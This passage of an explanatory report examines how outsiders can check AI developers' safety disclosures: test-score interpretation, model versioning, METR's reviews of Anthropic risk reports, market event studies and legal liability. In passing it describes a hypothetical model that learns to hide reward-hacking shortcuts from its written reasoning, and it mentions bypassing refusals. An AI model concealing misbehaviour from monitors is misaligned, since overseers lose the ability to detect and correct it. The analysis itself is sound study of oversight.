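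Readers need to know which version of a test a developer used. McCaslin and colleagues point out that for its report on o3, OpenAI changed ProtocolQA, a published test about laboratory procedures, from multiple choice to open-ended questions. The company had a good reason, which was to make the test harder and more realistic, but the same score means different things on the two versions. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest will score *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A score of 38% then means that the model knew about 17% of the answers, whereas the same score on the open-ended version means that it produced 38% of them without any options to choose from.

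Safeguards can also lower the score. If the test had 100 questions and the model refused 20, it got 38 of the other 80 right, or 47.5%. Someone who bypassed the refusals might therefore have a model that scores above the threshold.

Then there is the number of attempts. On 100 questions with one attempt each, chance alone gives a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.38 × 0.62 / 100) = 0.095

or 9.5 percentage points. The model's true score could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 48%, a range that includes the threshold. The figure could also be an average over single attempts when a real user would make many. If every attempt at every question had an independent 38% chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one right answer 99% of the time. In practice a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same questions, and the user has to recognize the right answer among the wrong ones,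 so the real figure would be lower. A reader who has only the single-attempt average cannot tell how much lower.

The 45% threshold was probably based on how well people scored. A model that scores 38% is well short of a good specialist if those people were specialists with a day to work and internet access, but not if they were students with an hour and no books. A comparison with novices may matter more than either, because the usual worry is that a model will help people who lack training. If novices score 15% unaided, a model that scores 38% could help them a good deal while still scoring below every expert.

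The last missing fact is the decision rule. If the developer set the 45% threshold before the test and promised to compare it with the top of the margin of error, this model failed. If the developer chose the threshold after seeing the score, it could have called almost any model safe, so the sentence should hardly change a reader's estimate of this model's safety.

Readers seldom get the facts they need to check the most serious claims. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) lists what a reader would need to check five common types of claim. They write that when a company reports that outside testers found its model gave no dangerous help with weapons, it almost never publishes the testing procedure or the reason for the threshold. In their view, AI safety has reversed normal scientific practice, because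 the most consequential claims are the hardest to reproduce. This is a position paper, and its reproducibility ratings for each type of claim are largely judgments.

Developers have a good reason to withhold some of this material, because publishing the questions from a weapons test could help somebody build a weapon. STREAM proposes that developers show such details to an independent body and print that body's statement in the report. But the need for secrecy does not explain most of the gaps in the example, because a terrorist would learn almost nothing from the format of the test, the number of refusals, the number of attempts, the qualifications of the human group or the date the company set its threshold.

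### Whether the tested model is the one in use

Even a fully documented result applies only to the model the developer tested. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies on 29 questions about how they identify, update and retire models and link them to safety tests. The average score was 16.4 out of 37, or 44%. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8.

In all nine cases, outsiders cannot match the model in use to the one in the safety document, and this gap matters more than the total. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, for example, gives detailed safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Programmers who pay to use the model choose from dated versions, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but the card does not identify which one produced the scores. An auditor who got a worse result could not tell whether OpenAI's figure was wrong or the model had changed.

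Only Anthropic, in its recent cards, named a fixed version that customers can call. Even in those cards, some figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. That is sensible caution in a danger test, but the resulting figure does not describe the product on sale. The same model may also behave differently depending on who sells it, because Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters to OpenAI's models by default and OpenAI's own API does not.

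Contract terms may also discourage outsiders from running their own tests. Six of the nine companies forbid benchmarking or restrict the use of their models for competing products. Cohere, which came close to OpenAI's score, explicitly bans benchmarking.

Abraham and Bucknall argue that companies could give customers a way to check whether a model has been swapped, and that its absence is a choice rather than a technical limit. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, labels each one with a code calculated from its contents, so an evaluator can later check that the model hasn't changed. A low score on the researchers' scale means that customers would struggle to find out if a company had swapped its models, not that it has done so. One researcher did all the scoring, and the other checked the evidence for it.

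### When outsiders saw the evidence

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report covering February to July, and METR could read both the public version and a private one. According to the public version, AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". This claim is specific, and one of the thresholds in Anthropic's framework depends on the size of that speedup.

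*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one, which was less definite. In private, the company put its central estimate just below 2 and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

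In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public report had therefore understated the acceleration, at least in the impression it gave.

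METR also made its own estimate after its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing employees and studying internal data. According to a summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores on a combined index of capability tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If that means 80% of the increase over the old rate, AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

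Anthropic's sentence may therefore have been literally true, but it gave a yes-or-no answer about a quantity that nobody could measure precisely enough to say whether it was above or below 2. A range with a central estimate would have been more informative, though less crisp. Readers of "not yet by a factor of 2" could not tell whether the factor was 1.3 or 1.97, and the difference affects how soon they should expect the company to cross its threshold. Five days after METR's review, Anthropic stated in its amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, citing what it expected of future models.

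Readers still cannot check METR's conclusions for themselves. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said rival developers could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing what they covered. The science is also immature, so full publication might not have settled the matter. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine them.

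The episode is a rough, single-case version of the test suggested earlier, in which people with full access and people with only the public documents rate the same risk. Access changed the answer to whether the models had crossed a threshold, which is what a framework's promises depend on. It did not change the overall rating, since METR also thought the risk was low.

Outside reviewers have sometimes been largely satisfied with the public account. METR read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) judged the evidence "generally clearly represented", though more analysis would have helped in places. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) was more critical of the chapter on automated research in the company's February risk report, objecting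 that the argument left out the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research before it could do all of it. METR published two versions of that review, one of the text as it stood and one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. In August Anthropic put a number on the acceleration, and METR could then say precisely where it disagreed.

The August report also contained admissions that no outsider had forced. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed a gap in one of its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests, that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. It also judged the risk from known chemical and biological weapons to be worse than it had previously assessed, and raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that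 he had expected little from these reports and had been wrong, because almost everything in the 186 pages was new and some of it was alarming. The classifier gap also shows that readers can't always check a specific claim. If Anthropic described that filter as working during those eleven months, the description was partly wrong, and readers could not have detected the error because the company was unaware of the gap.

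An unfavorable disclosure can also be testable by outsiders. Suppose a developer reported that during a training run it had mistakenly penalized a model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning, when it meant to penalize the shortcuts themselves. Suppose it also reported, with figures for both changes, that the model then mentioned shortcuts less often but took more of them without mentioning them. If the developer relied on that reasoning to notice misbehavior, it would be admitting that its mistake had made the model harder to monitor.

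Such an account would be a better disclosure than "not yet by a factor of 2" because it would give the size of the effect and describe a mechanism. Outsiders could not inspect the training run, but other developers could apply the same kind of penalty to their own models and see whether the models started to hide their shortcuts. Only someone with access inside the company could check Anthropic's sentence.

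## Do markets and other readers respond?

Even a claim that readers can check makes little difference if nobody acts on it. Researchers who study company reports usually look for a response in share prices, because prices are public and an investor who learns something from a report has a reason to trade on it. The main readers of AI safety documents are regulators, customers and researchers, whose responses are much harder to observe.

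### How an event study works

The standard tool is the event study. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, describes it as a way to measure an event's effect on the value of a company from market data. It works like this:

1. Choose the date of the event and a short window around it, often three days.
2. Take an earlier period, such as the previous year of trading, and estimate how the share normally moves with the market. The estimate has two parts: *β*, the percentage by which the share tends to move when the market moves 1%, and *α*, its average return on a day when the market doesn't move.
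3. For each day in the window, work out the return the share should have had, given what the market did, and subtract it from the actual return. The remainder is the abnormal return.
4. Add up the abnormal returns over the window.

If *Rₜ* is the share's return on day *t* and *Mₜ* is the market's, then

abnormal return on day *t* = *Rₜ* − (*α* + *β* × *Mₜ*)

There are more elaborate ways to estimate the expected return, but EventStudyTools' *Expected return models* advises against them for most studies with short windows.

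Suppose a share has an *α* of zero and a *β* of 1.2, and the company files its annual report on a day when the market falls.

| Day | Market | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filing | +0.5% | +0.6% | +0.4% | −0.2% |
| Of the filing | −1.0% | −1.2% | −3.2% | −2.0% |
| After the filing | +1.0% | +1.2% | +0.4% | −0.8% |
| Total | | +0.6% | −2.4% | −3.0% |

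The share lost 2.4% but was expected to gain 0.6%, so the abnormal return is −3.0%. If the share's abnormal return on an ordinary day has a standard deviation of 2%, the standard deviation over three days is 2% × √3, or about 3.5%, and a single loss of 3% is unremarkable. The average over 100 unrelated filings has a standard deviation of only about 0.35%, so an average loss of 3% would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The filings must be unrelated because 100 shares that fall together on the same day are closer to one observation than to 100.

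The method also assumes, as MacKinlay points out, that investors are rational enough for prices to reflect news at once. If they take months to notice a change in the text, as Cohen and colleagues found, a three-day window will miss the price reaction.

### Price reactions to company risk factors

Critics expected little from the SEC's 2005 rule on risk factors, because it didn't require companies to estimate how likely each risk was or how much it might cost. Some of the resulting disclosures supported their view. In 2009, for example, the gun maker Remington Arms warned investors about "weather and other Acts of God".

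Campbell, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings*, nevertheless found that investors learned something from the new sections. They counted words related to risk in about 9,000 annual reports. Because investors already knew that some companies were riskier than others, the researchers studied only the part of each count that a company's size, debts, past price swings and other characteristics did not predict.

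A company at the 75th percentile for risk wording had a three-day abnormal return 0.68 percentage points lower than one at the 25th. The result held after the researchers controlled for earnings surprises and changes in analysts' forecasts. Over the following year, the same difference in wording was associated with a *β* about 2.5% higher and with larger company-specific price swings. Words about risks to the whole economy were related to *β*, and words about the company's particular risks were related to its company-specific price swings. This pattern would not have appeared if investors were merely alarmed by a long list of risks.

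The gap between the share's buying and selling prices was also 2.7% narrower. This gap tends to widen when some traders know more than others, so the text seems to have reduced the advantage of insiders and specialists, even though it was bad news.

Kravet and Muslu (2013) tracked yearly changes in the number of sentences about risk in each company's whole report. When the number rose, stock prices became more volatile and analysts' forecast revisions varied more. The response was weaker where a company's risk text differed from that of others in its industry. Kravet and Muslu took this as some support for critics who call individual companies' warnings boilerplate.

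The market response also seems to have weakened over time. In *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?*, Beatty, Cheng and Zhang (2019) found that the markets for shares, options and bonds all reacted to unexpected risk disclosures from 2006 to 2008, but reacted significantly less from 2009 to 2014.

Beatty and colleagues found that the decline came from warnings that were new that year and, in the option and bond markets, also from warnings that companies had dropped. Repeated warnings did not drive the decline, as they would have if investors had simply grown tired of reading them every year. The risk sections had also become less closely related to a standard accounting measure of how near a company is to bankruptcy. Both findings suggest that the text itself had become less informative. Cohen and colleagues found that changes in filings predicted bankruptcies over a period that includes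 these years. The two studies can both be right, because Cohen and colleagues compared whole reports and did not test whether the link had weakened after 2008.

Investors have reacted more visibly to quarterly reports, in which companies need only describe material changes to their risks. *The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports* found that companies that gave such updates had lower abnormal returns around the filing than companies that did not. *Risk Factor Disclosures* (2023) found that the shares of such companies continued to do worse afterwards, so investors had taken in only part of the news on the day. In *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, Hope, Hu and Lu found that the market reacted more strongly to annual reports whose risk sections gave more specific details.

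The decline after 2008 is the most relevant of these findings for AI developers. The rule on risk factors seems to have worked for about three years before the disclosures lost much of their value. California's law has been in force for less than a year, so even good evidence that readers respond to safety disclosures now would not show that they will still respond in 2030.

### How many people open the reports

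*The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors* (Loughran and McDonald, 2017) examined download records from EDGAR, the SEC's online archive, for 2003 to 2012. Investors requested the average listed company's annual report only 28.4 times in the period immediately after filing. The number was only slightly lower for companies that had to file reports but had no publicly traded shares. Loughran and McDonald concluded that investors generally were not doing fundamental research, which means studying a company's business to judge its shares.

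The SEC's download records give only a rough count of an annual report's readers. Researchers have to remove downloads by computer programs, and *Using the EDGAR Log File Data Set* found that three methods of doing so can produce counts that differ by up to 27% for sample annual reports. The records also miss investors who get the report from the company's website or a data service. And removing the programs leaves out the machine readers whose rapid growth NBER described.

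Low readership is compatible with the price reactions that Campbell and colleagues found, because one reader with enough money can move a price. Low readership matters more when a document's effect depends on many readers. A system card that 30 people read closely may still inform a regulator, but it will not change which model most customers choose. Nobody appears to have published comparable download counts for system cards.

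### The Claude Mythos episode

Event studies are hard to apply to Anthropic and OpenAI because neither had publicly traded shares in the spring of 2026. A researcher has to use other companies' shares instead, and a safety document could move those prices in either direction. Alphabet and Meta are publicly traded, but one model's card matters little to companies of that size.

The episode that looks most like a market reaction to a safety disclosure concerns Claude Mythos Preview. It began late on Thursday, March 26, 2026, when *Fortune* reported that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a publicly searchable data store (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*). One was a draft blog post describing a new model as "by far the most powerful AI model we've ever developed" and far ahead of every other model in cyber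 capabilities. The draft also predicted a wave of models that could exploit software flaws much faster than defenders could respond, and set out a plan to give defenders early access.

Shares in American cybersecurity companies fell the next day, and Sharecast News (2026) linked the fall to the leak. Evgeniia Maliarenko of the financial site Oninvest reported that a cybersecurity share fund was down 6.1%.

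Anthropic officially announced the model on Tuesday, April 7, and published a system card with the announcement. Reuters' *US software stocks fall as Anthropic's new AI model revives disruption fears* (2026) reports that the company let only about 40 companies use the model because it had found thousands of security flaws, including some in every major browser and operating system. By late morning on Thursday, April 9, an index of large American software companies was down 3.1%. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* reports losses of up to 11.8% at the close, on a day when the broad market rose.

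B2B News' *Cybersecurity stocks slump on AI fears* (2026) reported that the same shares had also fallen in February, after Anthropic released a Claude tool that finds flaws in software and suggests fixes. The later fall therefore doesn't establish that investors sold because they read about a dangerous model.

| | February 23 | March 27 | April 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | Code-scanning tool, released the previous Friday | Leaked draft about Mythos | Mythos announcement, two days earlier |
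| Mythos system card public? | No | No | Yes |
| CrowdStrike | Nearly −10% | −7.8% at the day's low | −7.5% |
| Zscaler | Nearly −10% | −9.5% during the day | −11.4% |
| Cloudflare | More than −9% | −4.8% at the day's low | −8.6% |
| Palo Alto Networks | −3% | −8.2% at the day's low | −3.9% |

These four companies lost an average of about 8% each time, although the March figures come from during the day and probably overstate the loss at the close. No one could have read the system card until April.

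The April fall could have other explanations. Investors may have reacted to the model's capability, which the announcement supported with much more evidence than the draft. A strategist quoted by Reuters thought the discoveries showed both how weak existing software is and how fast AI is progressing. Investors may also have expected AI to replace products that these companies sell. The February fall followed a commercial product that came with no warning of danger, which suggests that fear of competition was enough by itself to cause a fall.

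The decision to withhold the model may also have mattered. Anthropic was giving up sales, which made its account of the model's power more believable. But keeping a competing product off the market should have helped software companies, at least for a while. Other news arrived the same day. The broker BTIG downgraded Zscaler, and another strategist mentioned renewed worries about private credit (lending by investment funds instead of banks). Neither Reuters nor CRN mentions the system card.

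The timing makes a formal test difficult. A three-day window centered on the announcement would have ended on Wednesday and missed Thursday's fall, while a longer window would have included the Zscaler downgrade. Investors may have needed two days to digest a long system card or, equally, to think about competition.

The leak further weakens the case that the card moved prices. Investors had known since March 26 about the model's capability, the cyber risk and the plan for restricted access, so prices should have responded only to what the card added. The March fall also showed that news about Mythos could cause losses of this size without a card. A fall in April was therefore about as likely whether or not investors had read the card, so it is almost no evidence that they had.

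Even if investors had read it, we would not know whether it worried them, because a more dangerous model might bring security companies more customers. On the day of the March fall, Kumaresan (2026) reported in *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble* that the investment bank Stephens expected AI like Mythos to increase threats rather than reduce the need for security. Shares in CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which were among the partners with access to the model, fell with the rest.

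The episode does show how much the market's response depends on who passes the information on. The draft was publicly accessible before *Fortune* wrote about it, but the shares fell only afterwards. Similarly, Baxter's shares had fallen only after a newspaper reported what the company had hinted at in its annual report two months before.

A cleaner test would use documents released without a new model, such as risk reports, corrections to system cards or reviews by outside evaluators. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which raised the company's rating of the risk from misaligned models, is one candidate. No event study of such documents seems to exist.

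### Bond yields around model releases

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, revised July 2026), Isaiah Andrews of MIT and Maryam Farboodi of Cornell avoided the problem of choosing companies by studying US government bonds. They took 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model, and examined what happened to bond yields, the interest rates investors earn by lending to the government.

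Government bond yields depend on what investors expect from the future, so beliefs about AI can affect them indirectly. People who expect AI to make everyone much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect it to kill them. In a simple economic model, either belief should push interest rates up. Greater uncertainty should push them down, because people save more as a precaution.

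Yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To see whether this might be chance, Andrews and Farboodi measured the changes around 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. If releases had no effect, a result this strong would occur about 4% of the time for a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release and 13% of the time for a window of 30 days, after a correction for testing many bonds at once. A second test, which shifted the yields in time and kept the release dates fixed, gave 8% and 15%. The evidence for an effect is therefore fairly good over the shorter window and weak over the longer one.

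In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release corresponds to a fall of about 0.1 percentage points in the yearly probability of an extreme outcome. This does not show that safety documents reassured investors, because the model counts both human extinction and unlimited abundance as extreme outcomes. In the model, slightly slower expected growth could also explain the same fall in yields. Andrews and Farboodi also discuss explanations that involve no change in beliefs about extreme outcomes or growth. For example, AI might enrich wealthy households that save a great deal, which would increase the demand for safe bonds.

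The study cannot separate the effect of a model's release on yields from the effect of its safety documents. The researchers chose release dates to capture news about capabilities. The window of three weeks on either side includes demonstrations, prices, first users' reactions and often a rival's launch, along with any system card. Yields began to move before the releases, perhaps because some outside testers already had the models.

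On Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, the expected arrival of general AI moved closer around 17 of the releases and further away around the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17, which suggests that capability mattered more than reassurance. To test the effect of the documents themselves, a study might compare releases that came with a system card with releases whose card appeared later or not at all, but 30 dates with overlapping windows would probably be too few to detect a small effect.

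### Readers who do not trade

Developers write system cards mainly for readers other than investors in other companies' shares. These readers can respond in ways that do not show up in prices, though there is little evidence about how most of them respond.

A regulator might respond to a safety disclosure by asking the developer to explain a passage, demanding a missing test or quoting the document in an enforcement case. In financial reporting, the SEC sends companies "comment letters" about faults in their filings, and in 2010 it told companies to avoid generic risk factors that could apply to anyone. Campbell and colleagues describe a letter in which the SEC criticized Credit Suisse's 2007 annual report, including its risk factors. Shareholders who accused the bank of hiding its exposure to mortgage-backed securities relied heavily on the letter in their lawsuit, which the bank settled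 for $70 million in 2011. No published study seems to trace a regulator's decision about an AI model to a passage in a safety disclosure. Some contact between regulators and developers is confidential, so the lack of a study is weak evidence that regulators ignore the documents.

A published result could lead business customers to choose a different model, ask for a contract term or keep a human in the loop. For instance, a company that lets AI agents browse the web has good reason to compare how often hidden instructions hijacked each model. There seems to be no study of whether buyers use published results this way. Chae and colleagues found that downloads of open-weight models had almost no relation to how fully the models' cards covered governance. This is some evidence of indifference, but people who download free models may differ from companies that sign large contracts. A useful study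 would follow purchases after developers reported very different results on the same test for two similar models. Asking buyers whether they had read the card would be less useful, since they could say yes after checking only that it existed.

Journalists do use the documents, although one article cannot show how often. In her report on the Mythos leak, Nolan noted that in February OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex as "high capability" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the first of its models to get that rating. She used this to tell readers that the Mythos warning was part of a wider change. She could cite the rating without understanding the tests behind it, but this made her article depend on OpenAI's own judgment. Her main news came from a document that Anthropic had not meant to publish. Nobody appears to have measured how often reporters use the test results in system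 cards, compared with press releases or the developers' own summaries.

Researchers have left the most evidence of close reading, such as METR's reviews and Simula's comparison of Anthropic's cards. Unlike most readers, they have the time and training to find the important passages. A stronger sign of a response would be readers acting differently because of a report, for example by adopting another developer's test, trying to reproduce a result or fixing a weakness that a rival had reported.

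### A model card with definite users

The best example of readers who could act on specific figures involves a much narrower model than Claude or GPT. In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that estimates whether an image shows child sexual abuse, and published a model card for it. Online platforms, investigators and child-safety organizations use such classifiers to find previously unidentified images, decide which cases to handle first and limit how much of this material staff have to view. Before OpenAI's release, they relied on a few classifiers whose makers published little about how well those tools worked.

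Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) assessed the card later that month in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*. Their co-author Margaret Mitchell was also the first author of the 2019 paper that proposed model cards. As that paper recommended, the card breaks down its results by estimated age, race and sex. The classifier's main signal correctly flagged about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups.

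The gap looks even larger in the miss rates. The classifier missed 38.7% of the images tagged as Black and between 9.7% and 15.5% of the others, which made it two and a half to four times as likely to miss an image tagged as Black. If the test images resemble those that platforms receive, a platform that relied on the average would protect Black children less than other children without knowing it.

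An organization that knows these figures could lower the classifier score at which it flags an image, send more of the uncertain images to human reviewers, or press OpenAI for better performance on the group that the classifier serves worst. A lower threshold catches more abuse but also flags more innocent pictures, and the card reports this tradeoff in some detail. Rodriguez and colleagues expect such figures to guide decisions about thresholds and human review, and to show researchers and funders where work is most needed. They also want OpenAI to investigate the cause of the gap and demonstrate an improvement.

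Their assessment is good evidence that expert readers found the card informative. The assessment came too soon after the release to show whether any organization had changed its settings or whether OpenAI had narrowed the gap. The authors are optimistic partly because greater transparency has reduced racial bias in other kinds of image recognition.

The classifier's card had advantages over a system card for a general-purpose model. The classifier has one task, its developer could test it on known cases, and its users can use the error rates to choose a threshold. A reader of the Fable card who learns that the risk from misalignment is "very low" has no comparable decision to make, unless that reader is a regulator or an outside evaluator. Even the classifier's figures would be more useful if other developers published theirs, because an organization unhappy with the 61.3% cannot tell whether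 a rival's product would miss more or fewer of these children.

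## Does legal liability make safety statements sharper or vaguer?

Readers who think a company has misled them can sue, or ask a regulator to sue. The prospect of a lawsuit influences what a company writes, and can make its safety statements either more precise or vaguer.

Shareholders or customers can argue that a company misled them by staying silent about a problem it knew of, so its lawyers will want it to disclose more. But the company can also be held liable for a false statement, and precise statements are easier to prove false than vague ones, so its lawyers will also want it to commit to as little as possible.

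Suppose a developer's filter stopped 92% of dangerous requests in a test. If the company fears a claim that it hid the other 8%, it has reason to publish the figure. If it fears that the test was flawed and the true figure is 70%, it is safer to write that its filters "may not stop every dangerous request", which is true of any filter. A company with both fears can write a long list of warnings so that it isn't accused of leaving something out, and keep them vague so that it isn't accused of getting something wrong.

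Even when liability works as intended, readers may not be better informed overall. In the earlier example, 20% of developers with dangerous models and 80% of the others could make a certain claim. Its presence lowered a reader's estimate of danger from 10% to 2.7%, and its absence raised the estimate to 31%. Suppose penalties cut the share among developers with dangerous models to 5%, because fewer companies dare to misreport, and the share among the others to 40%, because cautious lawyers delete true claims as well. The claim is then more believable and lowers the estimate to 1.4%. But only 37% of developers make it, down from 74%, and its absence raises the estimate only to 15%, because so many safe developers omit it too. On these invented figures, readers would be worse at telling safe developers from dangerous ones.

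Research on profit forecasts supports both predictions, according to a review in *Carrot or Stick?* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2014). American companies issue fewer forecasts than Canadian ones, which face fewer lawsuits, and companies tend to disclose less right after someone sues them. But executives also have a reason to announce bad news early, since this can prevent some lawsuits and make others cheaper to resolve.

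### The safe harbor for forecasts

In 1995 the US Congress worried that lawsuits were discouraging executives from telling investors what they expected to happen, so it passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act. The Act created a safe harbor, a legal rule that shields forward-looking statements, such as profit forecasts and plans for new products, from liability under set conditions. According to the law firm Katten's *Recent Cases Clarify When Risk Disclosures Trigger Liability*, a statement qualifies if it is immaterial, if the speaker did not know that it was false or misleading, or if the company labeled it as forward-looking and accompanied it with "meaningful cautionary statements".

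Adding warnings is especially useful to a company because judges usually dismiss such claims early, without asking what the executives knew. Congress did not define "meaningful", but the report accompanying the act said that warnings must carry substantive information and that "boilerplate warnings will not suffice". Nelson and Pritchard report that judges have refused protection to warnings that were cursory or too cryptic for an average investor. In 2004, six years before investors overlooked Baxter's revised warning about its infusion pump, a federal appeals court objected that the company's "cautionary language remained fixed even as the risks changed". However, a company does not have to list every risk, or even the one that makes its forecast wrong.

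On paper, then, companies earn protection by writing informative warnings, and text that would fit any company earns them nothing.

The safe harbor would not cover much of what AI developers publish about safety. Test results do not qualify because they describe the present or past. A promise to add safeguards before a future release is forward-looking, but the act protects only companies that already report to the SEC, and only against claims under the securities laws. It also excludes statements made in connection with a company's first sale of shares to the public (an IPO).

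### Companies with reason to fear a lawsuit

Before the SEC made risk factors compulsory in 2005, the safe harbor was the main legal reason to write them. Nelson and Pritchard used this to test whether the threat of lawsuits improves disclosure. For each year from 1996 to 2004, they estimated how likely each company was to face a class action for securities fraud. They then randomly sampled 181 companies that had ranked in the most exposed 10% at least once and 112 that had never ranked in the most exposed 40%, and followed both groups until 2010.

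| | High risk of lawsuits | Low risk of lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| Median length of risk factors, voluntary years | 265 words in 1996, then rising steadily | Never above 600 words |
| Median length, compulsory years | 6,602 words by 2010 | Typically less than half the other group's |
| Length relative to the management discussion, before 2005 | About 50% from 2000 | About 10% |
| Length relative to the management discussion, after 2005 | About 50% | Soon about 50% |
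| Median similarity to the previous year's text | 0.61 | 0.77 |

The similarity score is a Jaccard score for three-word sequences. If both years' texts have the same number of distinct sequences, a score of 0.61 means that about 76% of them recur the next year, and 0.77 means about 87%. Both groups reused most of their text, but the companies with more to fear (0.61) rewrote nearly twice as much of it and used more readable language. Among these companies, disclosure grew further as the risk of a lawsuit rose.

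These results favor the first prediction. Companies that expected lawsuits told more and kept it more up to date, while those that did not wrote little until the SEC forced them to. The compulsory rule then narrowed the gap. In 2005 the low-risk companies rewrote much of their text, though the raw similarity score soon returned to its old level. (After allowing for other differences between companies, Nelson and Pritchard still found that this group revised more under the new rule than before.)

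The researchers also found that, while disclosure was voluntary, high-risk companies' disclosures predicted how much share prices would fluctuate over the next year better than low-risk companies' disclosures did. After 2005 there was no detectable difference. Nelson and Pritchard (2016), the published version of the study, likewise describes the two groups as converging. The researchers' interpretation is that the low-risk companies caught up, but the high-risk companies' disclosures may also have become less informative. Beatty and colleagues found that markets reacted less to risk factors after 2008, which makes the second possibility hard to dismiss.

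Companies that attract lawsuits also tend to have more risks to describe, and statistical controls may not fully remove that difference. Length is also a doubtful measure of quality. Nelson and Pritchard used it because courts dislike cursory warnings, but a lawyer could score well by padding a list with generic hazards.

Publishing warnings may also make executives more forthcoming in other statements. Companies that first described their risks because of the 2005 rule later issued more forward-looking statements, according to a research summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2022). The researchers suggest that managers felt safer from lawsuits.

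### What judges and the regulator accept

If courts followed Congress's instructions, vague warnings would not qualify for the safe harbor. Cazier, McMullin and Treu (2021), in *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?*, tested whether courts do. The numbers here come from a 2018 draft of the paper. The researchers found 144 lawsuits from 2006 to 2015 in which a judge ruled on whether a company's warnings qualified, and analyzed the 231 annual reports involved. They measured the warnings' length, their specificity (by counting particulars, as Hope, Hu and Lu did) and the share of the text in sentences with stock industry phrases.

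Judges were less likely to reject warnings that were longer and less specific, the opposite of what Congress asked for. Standard industry phrases also seemed to help, but the effect was no longer statistically significant after controlling for specificity.

The judges' written reasons suggest why. When they rejected a company's warnings, they most often objected that it had left out a material risk, and a specific warning leaves out more than a general one. For example, "a fire at our Ohio plant could delay deliveries" leaves out floods, which "events beyond our control could delay deliveries" would cover. One judge, ruling for Motorola, noted that its risk factors ran to more than eight pages. Another approved a company's wording because it was "virtually identical" to language an appeals court had accepted. Judges normally follow precedent, which gives other companies a reason to copy wording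 that courts have approved.

The SEC also seems to reward standard wording. Cazier and colleagues examined 33,725 annual reports, about 5% of which had drawn an SEC letter criticizing the risk factors. Reports with more standard industry wording were less likely to receive one, perhaps because the same staff review a whole industry and notice anything unusual. Yet in a sample of 200 letters, the most common complaint was a lack of specificity. In 57 of these letters, the SEC asked companies to add a risk, and in only seven did it ask them to remove one. A director at one of the four largest accounting firms told the researchers that his firm keeps a database of risk factors and SEC letters, which lets it estimate a client's chance of receiving one.

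The study's 144 lawsuits leave out any company whose warnings were so clear that nobody sued. Specific warnings might prevent lawsuits and still be a disadvantage in the few that reach a judge. The study therefore shows that vagueness helps once a company is in court, but not that it is the better policy overall.

The two studies are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Fear of lawsuits makes companies write more and revise more often, while judges and regulators give them little reason to be brief or precise. This should produce long documents with some new information among many generic warnings, and American risk factor sections look much like that. *One Idea To Fix The SEC's Risk Factor Disclosure Rules* (Hakki, Nallengara and Ebersole, 2026) reports a complaint by the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, that a section meant to take two or three pages has become one of the longest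 in the annual report. Mondaq's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* describes his suggestion that companies could refer to a shared list of common hazards instead of repeating them.

### What SB 53 punishes

California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large frontier developers from making such statements about whether they are following their own safety frameworks. Neither ban applies to a statement that the company made in good faith and that was "reasonable under the circumstances".

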